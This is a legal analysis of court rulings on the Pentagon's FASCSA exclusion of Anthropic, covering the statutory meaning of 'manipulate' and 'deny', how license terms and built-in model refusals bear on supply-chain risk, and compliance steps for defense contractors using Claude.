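The majority gave the verbs neutral dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. To "manipulate" was to arrange, operate or control skillfully, and to "deny" was to decline to grant or allow. The majority said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." On this reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse requests to select targets has controlled the product's design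 so as to deny a function, even if it tells every customer about the refusal.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent was entirely about this definition. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit intentionally subversive acts by deceptive means. On that reading, the supplier in the example would fall outside the definition because it disclosed the restriction and deceived nobody. She warned that on the majority's reading, a supplier able and willing to enforce terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

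The statute's text gives each side some support. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest bad intent, and courts often read a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, and it wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary." In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements about the threats suggested a different reading, though he acknowledged that legislative history does not settle a law's meaning.

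Henderson's reading seems closer to what "manipulate" ordinarily means in a list that starts with "sabotage". The majority's reading better fits the purpose of keeping military systems working, because a refusal at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever the supplier intended.

### Could an ordinary license term make a supplier a risk?

CCIA objected that the decision treats open, legitimate license terms like hostile acts. It fears that the Pentagon could use FASCSA, which Congress wrote to guard against espionage, to force terms on suppliers. CCIA is not neutral, since it was one of the four associations that filed the TechNet brief supporting Anthropic, but its members sell the kind of software at issue.

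A company might supply mapping software under a license that bars its use in one country, and build the software to block maps of that country. Under the majority's definition, the company would be a possible supply chain risk because it controls how the software works so as to deny a function. The case is less clear if the license contains the same restriction but the software loads every map, because the majority relied partly on restrictions built into Claude and partly on uncertainty over what Anthropic's contract allowed.

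The best answer to CCIA is that the law requires more than meeting the definition. As under Section 3252, the head of the agency must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The supplier can respond and go to court. A limit on the number of users or a fee for extra copies would almost never justify such a finding. Any customer, including the military, may also decline a product that will not do what it needs.

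Not every license term is now dangerous, but a supplier in a real dispute over military use still has reason to worry. An exclusion goes further than a refusal to buy, because it also stops other companies from using the supplier in their Pentagon work. How well the safeguards protect a supplier depends on how closely a court checks them, and Lin found only boilerplate about less intrusive measures in the record for the parallel designation.

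Contractors that license their own software to the Pentagon should therefore look for terms that could stop the software from working or restrict a military use. They can then tell the Pentagon about those terms before any disagreement and specify in the contract who decides if one arises during an operation.

### What a contractor may do after both rulings

The rulings can be in effect at the same time. Lin's judgment does not cancel the FASCSA exclusion, which only the D.C. Circuit can review, and the D.C. Circuit did not revive Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

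| Use of Claude | Position after 29 September |
|---|---|
| In a product delivered to the Pentagon or connected to its systems | Barred without an exemption |
| As a tool for Pentagon contract work, such as coding or drafting reports | Barred if the contract includes the April memo's restriction; otherwise, do not use it without a written answer from the customer |
| In general company systems, such as payroll | Probably allowed, unless they help perform a Pentagon contract or the company has promised otherwise |
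| In work for a civilian agency | Allowed if the agency's contract permits it |
| In work for private customers | Allowed, unless the company has promised otherwise |

Contract tools remain the least certain case. The majority wrote of integrating Claude "into the Department's information systems," which describes a delivered product much better than a coding assistant on a contractor's own computer. A contractor could reasonably argue that the decision does not settle whether the statute covers such an assistant. But the April memo covers use on Pentagon contracts generally, and a company that has accepted that restriction must follow it even if a court might read the statute more narrowly.

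Civilian agencies are free to buy products that contain Claude, but Lin's judgment does not oblige them to.

Some companies may stop using Claude altogether. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome and published in Law360, lists that option among the steps for contractors to assess. It may suit a company that does almost all its work for the Pentagon, but neither ruling requires it.

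A contractor is unlikely to get another court to overturn the exclusion. FASCSA requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notification and bars other judicial review of action taken under Section 4713.

### Certifications already signed

The rulings did not cancel the certifications that contractors had already signed. If a company certified that it was using no Anthropic products on a contract as of 1 September, the statement's accuracy still depends on what the company was using on that date. A company that discovers its statement was false should correct it, even if the form cited the designation that Lin struck down.

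Lin's judgment also did not automatically release a subcontractor that had promised its prime contractor to remove Claude from its whole business. The subcontractor can ask the prime contractor to replace the form with one limited to work on the subcontract. The prime contractor has good reason to agree, since its own certification to the Pentagon covers Pentagon work and the government has conceded that it had no authority over other work. Until the prime contractor agrees in writing, the subcontractor could breach their agreement by using Claude in a product for private hospitals, even though no federal rule forbids that use.

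Using Claude again on Pentagon work would be a more serious mistake. A company that certified removal in August might, after reading about Lin's judgment, let its programmers return to Claude Code on the same Pentagon contract. The FASCSA exclusion and the April memo would still support the restriction, and any later invoice or certification that relied on the August certification could be false. The company should get written permission before anyone resumes using Claude on the contract.

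Both decisions came from Anthropic's suits against the government, so neither court ruled on a penalty for a contractor. The false statements law and the False Claims Act still apply to a wrong certification. Losing the next award may be a greater risk to a contractor than a lawsuit, because an official can deny the award without accusing the contractor of anything.

### After the deadline

The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, although accounts conflict on when Claude was removed from Maven. The statement concerned the Pentagon's own use, so it does not show that every contractor had removed Claude from its tools or filed an accurate certification.

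On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

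The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three reversals are weak evidence, because appeals courts reject most requests for full-court review. But this request is stronger than most because the panel was divided and the reading of a little-used statute is in dispute.

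A rehearing alone would not clear contractors to resume using Claude on Pentagon work. The panel's judgment only rejected Anthropic's challenge, so setting it aside would leave the Pentagon's exclusion in force unless the court also suspended the exclusion, which it declined to do in April. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not automatically remove the restriction from contracts that already contain it.

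The other case could return to the Ninth Circuit. Lin's final judgment made most of the government's paused appeal against the March injunction moot, but the government had 60 days to appeal the judgment. If it won that appeal, the Section 3252 designation could return. That would add little to what contractors must do while the FASCSA exclusion stands, but it would give the Pentagon a second basis for the ban if Anthropic later won in Washington. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would be much harder to revive, because the government has conceded that no statute supports it.

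Congress could change the result by amending either definition, for example by adding hostile intent to FASCSA's. Anthropic and the government could also settle. After the August judgment, Anthropic said it wanted to work "productively with the government," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Lin noted that the government was still discussing uses for the company's Mythos model. A contractor would then need a new instruction from its contracting officer, or a change to its subcontract, before putting Claude back into a Pentagon product.
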